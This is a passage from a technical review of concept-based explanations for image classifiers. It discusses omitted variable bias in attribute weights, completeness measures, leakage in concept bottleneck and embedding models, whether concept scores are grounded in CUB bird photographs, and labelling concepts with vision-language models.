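| home or hotel | 99.0% | bed, person, sink, sky, tree |
| commercial buildings or towns | 93.5% | building, floor, sidewalk, skyscraper, wall |
| water, ice or snow | 60.6% | building, floor, mountain, road, wall |
| forest, field or jungle | 40.2% | building, floor, road, tree, wall |
| workplace | 14.2% | bed, building, sky, tree |
| shopping or dining | 12.4% | person, shelf, sky, tree, windowpane |
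| indoor transport | 0% | seat, sky, tree |
| indoor sports or leisure | 0% | sky |
| mountains, desert or sky | 0% | building, mountain, wall |

Four more groups are at zero. One possible cause is a lack of relevant attributes. The only attribute with weight for indoor sports is sky, which counts against it, and nothing in that list could distinguish a gym from an office. But "mountain" is clearly relevant to the group of mountains, deserts and sky, and the explanation still reproduced none of that group's outputs.

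The other possible cause is that some groups have far more images than others. Suppose 60% of workplaces and 10% of homes contain a desk, and the network outputs "home" for 1,000 images and "workplace" for 100. Then 100 homes and 60 workplaces have a desk, so the best prediction for an image with a desk is still "home", and the explanation reproduces none of the "workplace" outputs. If there were 1,000 workplaces, 600 would have a desk, and the same attribute would reproduce 60% of the "workplace" outputs.

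The overall share would move in the opposite direction. With 100 workplaces, always predicting "home" is right for 1,000 of 1,100 images, or 91%. With 1,000 workplaces, predicting from the desk is right for 600 workplaces and 900 homes, or 75% of the images. Always predicting "home" has the higher overall share but is useless as an explanation, so a report also needs to give the share for each class.

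Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest both causes without measuring their effects separately, but their results help separate them. The ceiling of 78.0% came from the same images, with the same imbalance between groups, so the imbalance can account for at most part of the remaining 22 points when the inputs are good enough. Most of the gap between 46.2% and 78.0% must come from what the attribute labels lack, although the imbalance probably makes weakly informative attributes less useful. Refitting with equal weight for each group would show how much the imbalance matters, and any group that stayed at zero would need new attributes.

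### When the model uses an attribute that nobody labelled

A missing attribute lowers the share of predictions that the weighted sum reproduces, and it can also change the weights of the labelled attributes.

Suppose a model adds 2 points to the score for a species if the bird has striped wings, and ignores belly colour. The image set has labels for yellow bellies but none for striped wings. Stripes appear on 80% of the birds with yellow bellies and on 20% of the others. Stripes add an average of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points to the scores of yellow-bellied birds and 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points to the scores of the others. A least-squares fit gives "yellow belly" a weight of 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, although the correct weight is 0.

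This explanation could pass an ordinary test. If the model outputs the species whenever the wings are striped, and half of the birds have yellow bellies, belly colour alone will correctly predict 80% of its outputs on new images from the same source. Collecting more such images would only make the estimate of 1.2 more precise.

Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a general formula for cases where the effects add up:

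fitted effect = true effect of the included variables + expected effect of the omitted ones, given the included ones

They apply it to networks that learn from medical images when a relevant variable, such as the patient's sex, is left out. The same algebra applies when the included variables are attribute labels and the outcome is a model's score. With one labelled and one unlabelled attribute, the error in the labelled attribute's weight is the effect of the unlabelled attribute multiplied by the difference in how often it appears in images with and without the labelled one, here 2 × (0.8 − 0.2). The error is zero if stripes are equally common on both kinds of bird.

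The bias can also hide an attribute that the model uses. If the model added 1.2 points for a yellow belly and subtracted 2 for striped wings, the two effects would cancel out and the fitted weight for "yellow belly" would be 0. The L1 penalty would then remove that attribute from the explanation.

Blanks cause a similar error even when the right attribute is in the vocabulary. Suppose a model adds 2 points for a wheel, 500 of 1,000 images show one, and annotators recorded only 250 of them. If the analyst counts blanks as absences, a third of the 750 "absent" images have a wheel, which raises the average score of that group by 0.67 points. The fitted weight for "wheel" falls from 2 to 1.33. If another attribute often appears with wheels, the fit may assign some of the lost weight to it.

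Several checks could expose the error in the bird example:

- **Sort the images by how far the explanation misses the model's score.** Striped birds score 0.4 points above the prediction if they have yellow bellies and 1.6 above it if they do not. Birds without stripes all score below it. Anyone looking through the sorted images has a good chance of noticing the stripes.
- **Label the suspected attribute on a random sample and refit.** With both attributes included, the weights should be close to 2 for stripes and 0 for yellow bellies.
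- **Use images where the two attributes occur together less often.** If stripes were equally common on both kinds of bird, the weight for "yellow belly" would fall to 0.
- **Edit the belly colour and nothing else.** The model's score should not change.

Refitting is less reliable when the attributes nearly always appear together. Pfeuffer and colleagues show that the squared error in an estimated effect can be as large as the error in the fitted scores multiplied by 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the strongest correlation between the two sets of variables. When half the birds are yellow-bellied, ρ is 0.6 and the multiplier is about 1.6. When ρ is 0.95, the multiplier is about 10, so a small sample of labels might not be enough.

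### Why an unnamed remainder does not correct the weights

In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) propose using unnamed "pseudo-concepts" in place of the missing attributes. They construct these from a model's internal features, after removing everything that the labelled concepts can predict linearly, and then fit the labelled concepts and pseudo-concepts together. They tested this on restaurant reviews that people had edited to change one concept at a time, so the true effects were approximately known. With two of the four concepts hidden, the average error in the estimated effects for one language model was 1.02, compared with 1.29 for a fit to the remaining labels alone.

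This improvement probably comes from more accurate predicted scores rather than better weights. In a least-squares fit, adding inputs that are uncorrelated with the labelled concepts leaves the weights of those concepts unchanged, so the weight for "yellow belly" in the bird example would still be 1.2. Gao and Chen estimate an effect by predicting the score for the changed concept and subtracting the model's actual score for the original text. The pseudo-concepts make the predicted score more accurate, which reduces the error even if the weights stay the same.

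ELUDE has the same limitation, because stage 2 cannot change the attribute weights from stage 1. If stage 1 gives "yellow belly" a weight of 1.2, the remainder can reproduce the model only by adding 2 points for stripes and subtracting 1.2 for a yellow belly. The total would then be right for every bird, but the part of the explanation that uses named attributes would still be wrong. The increase from 46.2% to over 75% therefore shows that the eight directions contain information the labels lack, but it doesn't confirm the weights of the 29 attributes.

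More recent work has kept the same order of fitting. *From Concepts to Judgments* (2026), which predicts how attractive a photograph is to people, adds a residual predictor after the concept model and leaves the concept model unchanged. The part of the prediction based on named concepts therefore stays readable, but it also keeps any bias it already had.

A residual is more useful as a measure of how much the vocabulary leaves out. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a residual to a bottleneck model and tests it with full and reduced sets of concepts. On animal photographs with an incomplete set, the residual raised accuracy by more than 23 percentage points. The gains were comparatively small when the set was complete.

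### Completeness scores

Instead of fitting weights, an analyst can ask whether a set of concepts contains enough information to recover the right classes. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure this with a completeness score. They represent each concept as a direction in one of the network's layers and calculate how far an image's features lie along it. A small trained network, g, then tries to rebuild the features from these concept scores alone, and the original network's remaining layers turn the rebuilt features into a class. The completeness score is:

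(accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the original network − accuracy of guessing)

With 50 classes, guessing is right 2% of the time. If the network is right for 90% of images and the rebuilt features give the right class for 79%, completeness is (79 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 87.5%.

Missing a single concept can reduce completeness from 100% to 0%. In an example by Yeh and colleagues, the output depends on whether an odd or even number of concepts is present, so one unknown concept can always reverse the answer. A low score is therefore a good reason to collect more labels, but it does not mean that the existing concepts are irrelevant.

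A high score is harder to interpret. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, point out that Yeh and colleagues compare predictions with the true classes, not with the network's outputs. Suppose the network and the rebuilt features are each right for 80% of images but make their mistakes on different ones. Completeness is then 100%, even though the two agree on only 60% of the images. Kůr and colleagues instead measure how well the concepts recover the network's output scores. They note that even if recovery were perfect, the meaning of the concepts would still have to be checked separately.

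Comparing with the network's outputs would still not show which concepts the network uses. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that, for a yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no output, the part of the score that depends on the concept only measures how strongly the two are associated. In the bird example, the model ignores belly colour, but the completeness of "yellow belly" is still (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 60%, because belly colour reproduces 80% of the outputs and guessing reproduces 50%.

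Labelling the stripes would raise the completeness of the pair to 100%, but "yellow belly" would still get some of the credit. Yeh and colleagues divide completeness between concepts using ConceptSHAP, which averages each concept's contribution over every order in which the concepts could be introduced. If "yellow belly" comes first, it adds 60% and stripes add the other 40%. If stripes come first, they add 100% and "yellow belly" adds nothing. On average, "yellow belly" gets 30 of the 100 points, even though it has no effect on the output.

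Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, acknowledge that even a random direction carries some predictive information, whether or not it affects the output. The restaurant reviews show that a high completeness score guarantees little in practice. *CEBaB* (2022), which introduced the reviews, reports that four concepts had a completeness above 0.9 for every model tested. Yet according to Gao and Chen, many popular explanation methods failed to estimate the effects of those concepts accurately.

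### Testing whether a measure can detect a bad explanation

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations of known quality. They took a ResNet50 that classifies 101 kinds of object and used its last layer as a perfect explanation, with one direction and one importance weight for each class. They then replaced the importance weights with random numbers, and then replaced the directions too. A good measure should give a worse score at each step.

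The completeness measure of Yeh and colleagues did the opposite, matching the network's output for 9.0% of images with the perfect explanation and 97.6% with the fully random one. Its mapping g had about a million trained parameters in this test, so it could probably extract the class from almost any large set of directions. Randomizing only the importance weights did not change the result, because the measure never uses them.

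Kumar and Ahuja propose SURF, a measure with no trained parameters. It multiplies each concept score by its importance weight, adds up the products and compares the sums with the network's scores for all classes. With random importance weights, the sums still matched the network's top class for 97.5% of images. But their rank correlation with the network's class scores was only 0.13, and the distance between the predicted probabilities was 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1.

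This is a reason for caution about the share of predictions reproduced, which also considers only the top class. The test makes that measure look worse than it would for a list like ELUDE's, because each class in the test had its own direction. Random importance weights therefore only rescaled the class scores, whereas random weights on shared attributes such as "floor" would change the top class far more often. Still, the comparison over all classes takes almost no extra effort and can reveal errors that don't change the top class.

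Kumar and Ahuja also used SURF to compare seven methods that discover concepts without labels. One method matched the top class for 98.9% of images but had a probability distance of 0.63. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds the features from a few active directions at a time, had the lowest distance, 0.20. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful to the original network. These results do not rank explanations based on labelled attributes. They also do not show whether a direction has the right name, because SURF checks only the numbers the directions produce.

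Changing a concept and observing the output comes closer to testing whether the model uses that concept. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for the smallest set of concepts that guarantees the output if left unchanged, and the smallest set that would alter the output if changed. A concept that only co-occurs with one the model uses should appear in neither set, if the two can be changed independently. But this method changes the network's features rather than the image. Kumar and Ahuja warn that deleting a concept from the features may also affect other concepts, or may produce features unlike those of any real image, for which the network's output may be meaningless.

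## Building the classifier on attributes, and what class-level labels do to it

A weighted sum of attributes only approximates a trained model, so it can miss things that the model uses. A concept bottleneck model is meant to avoid this by calculating the class only from concept scores. Those scores explain the decision only if they respond to the properties they are named after. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from CUB's bird photographs, usually with attribute labels that are the same for every photograph of a species.

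### Two stages and three ways to train them

The first stage of a bottleneck model, g, turns an image x into a list of concept scores. The second stage, f, turns the scores into a class and is often a linear classifier. Each training image has concept labels, c, and a class label, y. If L_C is the loss for the concepts and L_Y the loss for the class, Koh and colleagues compare three procedures:

- Independent training fits g to minimise L_C(g(x), c) and separately fits f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y). The second stage learns from the recorded labels and receives predicted scores only when the model is in use.
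- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the scores that g produces, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both stages at once, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ × L_C(g(x), c).

The weight λ sets how much errors in predicting the concepts count in joint training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier with an unusually narrow layer. A very large λ gives nearly the same result as sequential training.

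In 2020, the three procedures gave these results on CUB:

| Model | Correct species | Correct concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 90.7%, from linear classifiers on its features |

Joint training recovers most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. It can do so because errors in predicting the species also change g, the function that outputs the concept scores. This may push those scores towards whatever separates the species.

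Training on concepts can make a classifier more robust to changes in background. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own type of background during training, and the backgrounds were shuffled for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 63% of test images, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Several species with different backgrounds share each concept, so the background is less useful for predicting concepts than for predicting species.

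### Correcting a concept

If f takes scores between 0 and 1, a person can correct a concept score by setting it to 1 for "present" or 0 for "absent". In the sequential and joint bird models, f takes unbounded scores, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". They also corrected related concepts together, because someone who can see that a wing is red also knows that it isn't blue.

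The recorded labels served as the person's corrections. For the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. With all ten corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, as expected, because its second stage had learned from true labels. A joint model with too small a λ became slightly worse when corrected.

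Setting an attribute score to its correct value can make the prediction worse. Suppose f has learned to treat a "black wing" score of 0.7 as a sign of one species and 0.95 as a sign of another. If someone sees a black wing and sets the score to 1, this will push the answer towards the second species, even when the bird belongs to the first.

Hidden parts cause a further mismatch between corrections and training labels. In the bird experiments, a correction set a concept to "absent" if its part was not visible in the photograph, but the training label could still be "present" because labels were assigned by class.

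### How 312 attributes became 112

Koh and colleagues found CUB's attribute labels, each from a single worker, too noisy to use directly. Different workers, for instance, might call the same belly "red" or "rufous" (reddish-brown). They therefore processed the labels in two steps:

1. For each species and attribute, they took a majority vote over the photographs. If workers had marked the attribute in more than half of them, every photograph of that species got the label "present", and otherwise every photograph got "absent".
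2. They kept only attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote.

This left 112 attributes in 28 groups. Suppose a species has 60 photographs and workers marked red wings in 32 of them. The vote gives all 60 the label "red wing", including the 28 where nobody marked red wings. If workers had marked red wings in four fewer photographs, none would get the label. If 27 workers called the belly red, 27 called it rufous and six chose another colour, the species would have no belly colour label.

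The vote removes real differences as well as mistakes, since males and females of a species can have different plumage. The second step also discards any attribute found in fewer than ten species, even though a rare attribute may be the best way to identify a bird.

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels with the workers' original labels for the same 112 concepts. The two sets agreed on about 82% of image-concept pairs, which leaves about 20 disagreements per photograph. When the researchers kept only the labels that workers were most certain of, agreement rose to just 84%, so doubtful labels are not the main cause of the disagreements.

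In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked a concept that is absent in the class-level label. Minority plumages, split votes and workers' mistakes would all have this effect. In the rest, the worker had not marked a concept that is present in the class-level label, often because the part was out of sight.

The user study *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) had to avoid these hidden concepts because its participants judged concept predictions for two similar sparrows. It kept only photographs in which every relevant part was clearly visible.

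### Getting every concept right without seeing any of them

Suppose a species has the class-level label "yellow belly", and the belly is visible in 42 of its 60 test photographs. A detector that reports a yellow belly exactly when one is visible will match 42 of the 60 labels, or 70%. A model that recognises the species from its bill, and has learned that this species has a yellow belly, will match all 60.

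The same works for all 112 concepts, because there are only 200 species and so at most 200 different rows of labels. A model that always recognises the species can output the right row and score 100% on concepts, even if none of them is visible. A linear layer on top of features that separate the species can learn this mapping without an explicit table.

Training even rewards the model for reporting belly attributes that aren't visible. For each of the 18 photographs with a hidden belly, the usual loss is −log(0.05) = 3.0 if the model gives a low score of 0.05, but only −log(0.95) = 0.05 if it infers a score of 0.95 from the species.

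The published accuracies are consistent with such a lookup. The joint model gets the species wrong for 19.9% of photographs and the concept wrong for 3.1% of photograph-concept pairs. A pure lookup would produce the same figures if the species it confused differed in about 17 of the 112 concepts (3.1 / 19.9 × 112), which is plausible for birds that are easy to mix up. The 96.9% concept accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model detects concepts, although these figures don't prove that it uses a lookup.

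A detector that perfectly reproduced the workers' labels for each photograph would score only about 82%, so accuracy far above that must come partly from predicting what is typical of the species.

### Leakage and concept embeddings

Even a score that responds to the right part can leak information about the species, and joint training encourages this. If the score for "black wing" is usually 0.95 for one species and 0.75 for another, both values mean that the wing is black, but f can use the difference to tell the species apart.

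*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested models that had only one concept. The jointly trained model made far fewer errors than a classifier given the concept's true value, so its concept score must have contained information beyond that value. Independently and sequentially trained models did about as well as that classifier.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives a clearer example, in which a model must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only the concepts "4" and "5". If the images contain no 4s or 5s, both concepts are always absent, so their true values are useless. Concept scores between 0 and 1 can still help because they vary with the digit's shape.

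Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish leakage about the class from leakage about other concepts. Both have definitions in terms of mutual information, I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If Ĉᵢ is the score for concept i, Cᵢ its true label and Y the class, then:

- leakage about the class occurs when I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
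- leakage about another concept, j, occurs when I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Identifying one of 200 equally common species takes log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 bits of information. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, but a score with four values that can be reliably told apart can supply two.

Concept embedding models allow much more information through on purpose. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, wanted to keep accuracy high when the vocabulary is too small for the task. Their model represents each concept with two lists of numbers, or embeddings, one for when the concept is present (c⁺) and one for when it is absent (c⁻). It calculates both from the image, along with a concept score p, and mixes them:

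embedding passed to f = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

If c⁺ is (3, 1), c⁻ is (0, 2) and p is 0.1, then f receives (0.3, 1.9). If a person sees that the concept is present and sets p to 1, f receives (3, 1) instead. To make such corrections effective, training randomly replaces p with the recorded label for an average of a quarter of the concepts at a time.

The embeddings differ from image to image, so two black-winged birds can both have p = 1 while one has the embedding (3, 1) and the other (3, −1). The concept scores that a person reads are identical, but f can still distinguish the birds by their embeddings. With 16 numbers per embedding, f receives 1,792 numbers for the 112 concepts.

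Some of the results that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present as strengths also suggest that the embeddings record the species. In the embedding for "white wings", a bird's nearest neighbours tend to be birds of the same type. When they trained a model on a quarter of CUB's concepts, a linear classifier could predict the other concepts from its embeddings with 94.3% accuracy. They take this as a sign of meaningful representations, but every photograph of a species had the same labels, so the species alone would have been enough to predict them.

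High accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts mean anything. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that when a bottleneck is added to a trained network, even random directions in place of concepts can give competitive accuracy. With enough random directions, f can reconstruct the original features.

### How well the true labels identify the species

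If a model's answers depended only on the 112 concepts, its accuracy should be close to what the concepts themselves allow. Saralajew and colleagues estimated this by training classifiers on the workers' image-level labels, without the photographs. The best of three types of classifier identified 37.5% of the species correctly, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Common bottleneck and embedding models exceed 70%. (They left out the class-level labels, which would have allowed a simple lookup.)

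The paper stresses that the 37.5% is a reference point, not an upper limit. The labels are noisy, and a photograph can show degrees of a property that a yes-or-no label cannot express.

Label noise alone can greatly affect accuracy. Suppose ten similar species each differ from the correct one in a separate set of five concepts, and the classifier picks the species that matches the most labels. If each label is wrong 20% of the time, the classifier ranks the correct species above any one of the ten with a probability of 94%, and above all ten with a probability of 0.94¹⁰, or about 55%. If labels are wrong only 5% of the time, the probability for all ten rises to 99%. A model that predicted the concepts more reliably than the workers recorded them could therefore exceed 37.5% without any leakage.

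The gap between 37.5% and over 70% is a good reason to look for other sources of information, but its size does not measure how much a model leaks.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Saralajew and colleagues first tested whether models bypass their own concept scores. They recorded trained models' scores for each photograph and fitted a new linear classifier to predict the species from those scores. If a model relies only on its scores, this classifier should be about as accurate as the model. They repeated the test with the scores rounded to present or absent, and with the models' internal embeddings.

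| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores | From embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | none |
| Concept embedding | class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Joint bottleneck | image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | none |
| Concept embedding | image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% |

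The embedding model loses 7 points when only its concept scores are available, or 15 if it was trained on image-level labels. Using its embeddings recovers nearly all of the loss, so someone who reads only the concept scores misses part of what determines the model's answer. The bottleneck model's smaller gaps may be partly due to how the new classifier was fitted, since the model's own second stage was trained together with the first.

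Rounding the concept scores is a common remedy for leakage because it removes differences such as that between 0.95 and 0.75. With class-level labels, rounding lowers accuracy by less than one point. The model has learned to reproduce a pattern of present concepts for each species, and rounding preserves the species information in that pattern.

A second experiment looked for how this information gets into the scores. The main suspect was the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect a feature. In standard networks it covers most or all of the image, so a score for "tail colour" can use the head. BagNet is a network whose features each depend on one small square patch. Saralajew and colleagues trained versions with different patch sizes on 224 × 224 images, using class-level concept labels and no species labels, and then measured how well the concept scores predicted the species:

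| Area available to each feature | Correct concepts | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Limiting each feature to a patch that covers about 2% of the image lowers species accuracy by 29 points. This is strong evidence that standard concept scores depend heavily on things outside the named part. However, some of the loss occurs because a small patch cannot show all of the named part, such as the shape of a wing or a pattern that spans the whole back. BagNet may also differ from ResNet50 in other ways, so the 29 points can't be attributed to patch size alone.

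Training the 33-pixel model jointly, by adding the species loss, made its concept scores better at separating species and raised species accuracy from 43% to 55%. However, the scores matched their own labels less often, and concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

The length of the feature vector is another possible route. A standard bottleneck computes a concept score by multiplying the length of the feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Only the angle reflects how well the features match the concept. In one bottleneck model, the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores, and fixing both reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. The experiment on patch size used only angles, so it can't show how much the lengths contribute in other models.

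Saralajew and colleagues point out that the 33-pixel model's 43% is near the reference of 37.5%, and conclude that its scores carry about as much species information as the true concepts. The comparison is loose because the 43% comes from a model trained on class-level labels and the 37.5% from image-level ones. The same model trained on image-level labels reached only 25%, and the audit doesn't define how wide the range around the reference should be. Similar totals could also come from different evidence, as the location tests show.

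Another result partly supports the majority vote. In the audit, the embedding model matched 81.2% of the workers' image-level labels after training on class-level labels, but only 79.8% after training on image-level labels. For the 33-pixel model, the figures were 80.0% and 74.8%. Taking the majority vote within a species removes enough noise to make the concepts slightly more predictable, even on individual photographs. This does not show that the predictions use the right evidence, because the class-level labels themselves match about 82% of the image-level labels, so a model could do equally well by identifying only the species.

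### Whether the scores depend on the named part

Each score of the 33-pixel model comes from the patch that best matches the concept, so we can trace exactly which part of the bird produced it. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often this patch was within about 34 pixels of CUB's mark for the right part. They included only cases where the concept was present and correctly predicted, the part was visible, and the worker was reasonably certain.

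| Part named by the concept | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model finds the right place for most head concepts and few others. The scores for body, wing and tail concepts mostly come from the head, which is the most useful part for recognising a species. Both versions use the same small patches, so grounding the scores depends on the choice of labels as well as on restricting the area.

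Image-level labels give more balanced results, but the results for tails and legs are still poor. These parts are small and the model's responses lie on a coarse grid, so some of the misses may be measurement errors. A stricter test compared pairs of concepts with the same description, such as the same colour on two different parts. The response was closer to the correct part 57% of the time with image-level labels and 52% with class-level labels, compared with 50% by chance.

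Embedding models have no such map of responses, so Saralajew and colleagues blurred the named part and measured the change in the concept score. For a concept embedding model trained on class-level labels, the score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring an unrelated part lowered it by 0.031, and blurring a random area by 0.017. Blurring the named part still changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores would have given little indication of why.

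In the 33-pixel model, the same test lowered the score by 0.437, but its scores run from −1 to 1, so the two drops are not directly comparable. Consistent with the location test, blurring the head in this model lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

Earlier work had found similar problems. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) introduced a benchmark that compares where a concept responds most strongly with CUB's part marks. According to Saralajew and colleagues, most concepts of standard bottleneck models failed this benchmark with all eight networks tested. The benchmark paper's own model predicts concepts from specific parts of the feature map, which improved both the locations and the accuracy.

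In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered parts of images with black patches. On CUB, covering the relevant part changed a bottleneck model's concept scores by 0.113 on average, and covering an irrelevant part changed them by 0.107. For a concept embedding model, the changes were 0.035 and 0.034. In one example, the model still predicted the tail colour correctly with the tail covered, presumably from the colour of the head or body.

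They also tested artificial images in which the shape at one position gave no information about the shapes at the others. On these images, covering the relevant shape changed the bottleneck model's scores by 0.500, and covering an irrelevant one changed them by only 0.052. This suggests that the bottleneck model fails on CUB largely because concepts occur together, a problem that class-level labels make worse by giving every image of a species the same combination. But the embedding model did badly even on the artificial images, with changes of 0.380 for relevant shapes and 0.355 for irrelevant ones, so its problem can't come from the labels alone.

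### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that removing all leakage would make bottleneck models useless for most real tasks, because concept vocabularies are nearly always incomplete. If recognising a reptile requires scales and nobody labelled scales, a model restricted to the labelled concepts will fail, however well it detects them. The missing information has to reach the second stage some other way.

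He calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept stays in the component that a correction replaces. A correction then changes the concept and leaves everything else intact.

To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss:

L_Y(f(g(x) with every concept set to its true label), y)

The model has to predict the class well even after someone has corrected every concept. Storing a second copy of the concepts elsewhere doesn't improve those predictions, so the rest of the model's capacity is free for information the labels leave out. Independent training is the extreme case, in which f is trained only on the loss for class predictions made with corrected concepts.

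He tested the idea on CUB with 22 concepts instead of 112. A model with 500 unnamed numbers alongside its concept scores, trained with the extra loss term, identified the species in 73.3% of images, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck with almost no leakage. The two models' concept scores were about equally good at ranking images with a concept above those without it (93.7% and 93.9%, where guessing gives 50%). The first model also did better when concept scores were corrected.

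Its weights were also similar to the independent model's. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for a species were the same in both models. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. Without the extra loss term, the overlap with the independent model was only 2.0.

This refutes the claim that leakage always makes corrections ineffective, though Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that it sometimes does. Several leaky models stopped responding to corrections when the vocabulary was incomplete, including embedding models trained without random corrections. He also accepts that leakage can do harm when new images differ from the training data, and that it may help a model exploit accidental correlations.

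His defence of such models as explanations is weaker. He argues that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete vocabulary, so a leaky model is no worse in this respect. But the independent model's answer follows entirely from 22 readable scores, so a person can reconstruct how the model reached it, even though the model is wrong more often. In the leaky model, 500 unnamed numbers may have determined the answer.

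His tests on birds also use class-level labels throughout. A concept score meant to describe the belly could depend only on the head and still rank images well, receive a large weight and respond to corrections, so none of his measures would reveal the error.

The two papers disagree about whether CUB's 112 concepts are complete, but each is right about the labels it refers to. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the concepts complete because each species has a unique row of class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues call them incomplete because the labels workers recorded for each photograph do not identify the species. The class-level labels are complete only because the majority vote that produced them used the species.

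They agree on more than their titles suggest. Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be useful when concepts are missing. They do not want to eliminate every source of extra accuracy, but they want researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also wants to control leakage and keep it apart from the concept scores. A separate set of unnamed numbers, whose contribution can be measured, would partly satisfy both. It would not ground the concept scores, which could still come from the wrong part of the bird.

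Neither paper tests what happens when people correct a model using only what they can see in a photograph. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections, and Espinosa Zarlenga simulated them with the recorded labels. On CUB, these labels include concepts that are typical of the species but hidden in the picture, so a simulated correction can give the model information that a person looking at the photograph would not have.

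## Filling gaps with machine labels and a few human ones

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, can check one concept on about 1,000 images for 14 cents, according to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. At that price, an analyst can fill most of the blanks in a label table, or label a set of concepts that nobody has labelled by hand. But the model's mistakes end up in the explanation, and their number depends on the concept and the images.

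### From concept names to a trained model

Most bottleneck models with machine labels follow the same four steps:

1. Ask a language model which visual features distinguish the classes, or start from features inside a trained network and have a model name them.
2. Remove duplicates, class names and anything that a photograph can't show.
3. Have a vision-language model or an open-vocabulary detector label the images.
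4. Train a concept detector on these labels, then a linear classifier that predicts the class from the concept scores.

The filter in step 2 lets some odd names through. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" in published vocabularies for CUB's birds. The labelling model still scores these names, and the scores can affect the predicted species.

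There are three common ways to do step 3, and they tend to fail in different ways. Label-free concept bottleneck models (LF-CBM, 2023) use CLIP, which turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar when an image and a phrase match. This similarity serves as the label, but it is not a probability and has no natural cut-off. A photograph of a blackbird might score 0.27 for "black wing" and 0.25 for "white wing", because both phrases are about bird wings.

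VLG-CBM (2024) uses Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase. The boxes give locations, but detectors often box the right object when it has the wrong property, as OWLv2 did with the dog and the frisbee. To save work, VLG-CBM searches each image only for the concepts listed for its class, so the labels already depend on the class.

Debole and colleagues also asked LLaVA-Phi3, a small multimodal model, directly whether each concept was in each image. Each question began by naming the image's class, so the model could answer from what it knew about the class without using the picture. If the model failed to answer yes or no after a second prompt, the software stored the concept as absent, which is the familiar mistake of treating a missing answer as a negative.

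### How well machine labels match expert ones

Debole and colleagues compared the three labellers with existing human labels on three image sets, using the same vocabulary for every method. Shapes3d has computer-rendered scenes with 42 concepts for colours, sizes and shapes, and CelebA has photographs of faces with 39 attributes. For CUB they used the usual 112 concepts. The table gives precision, then recall, averaged over concepts.

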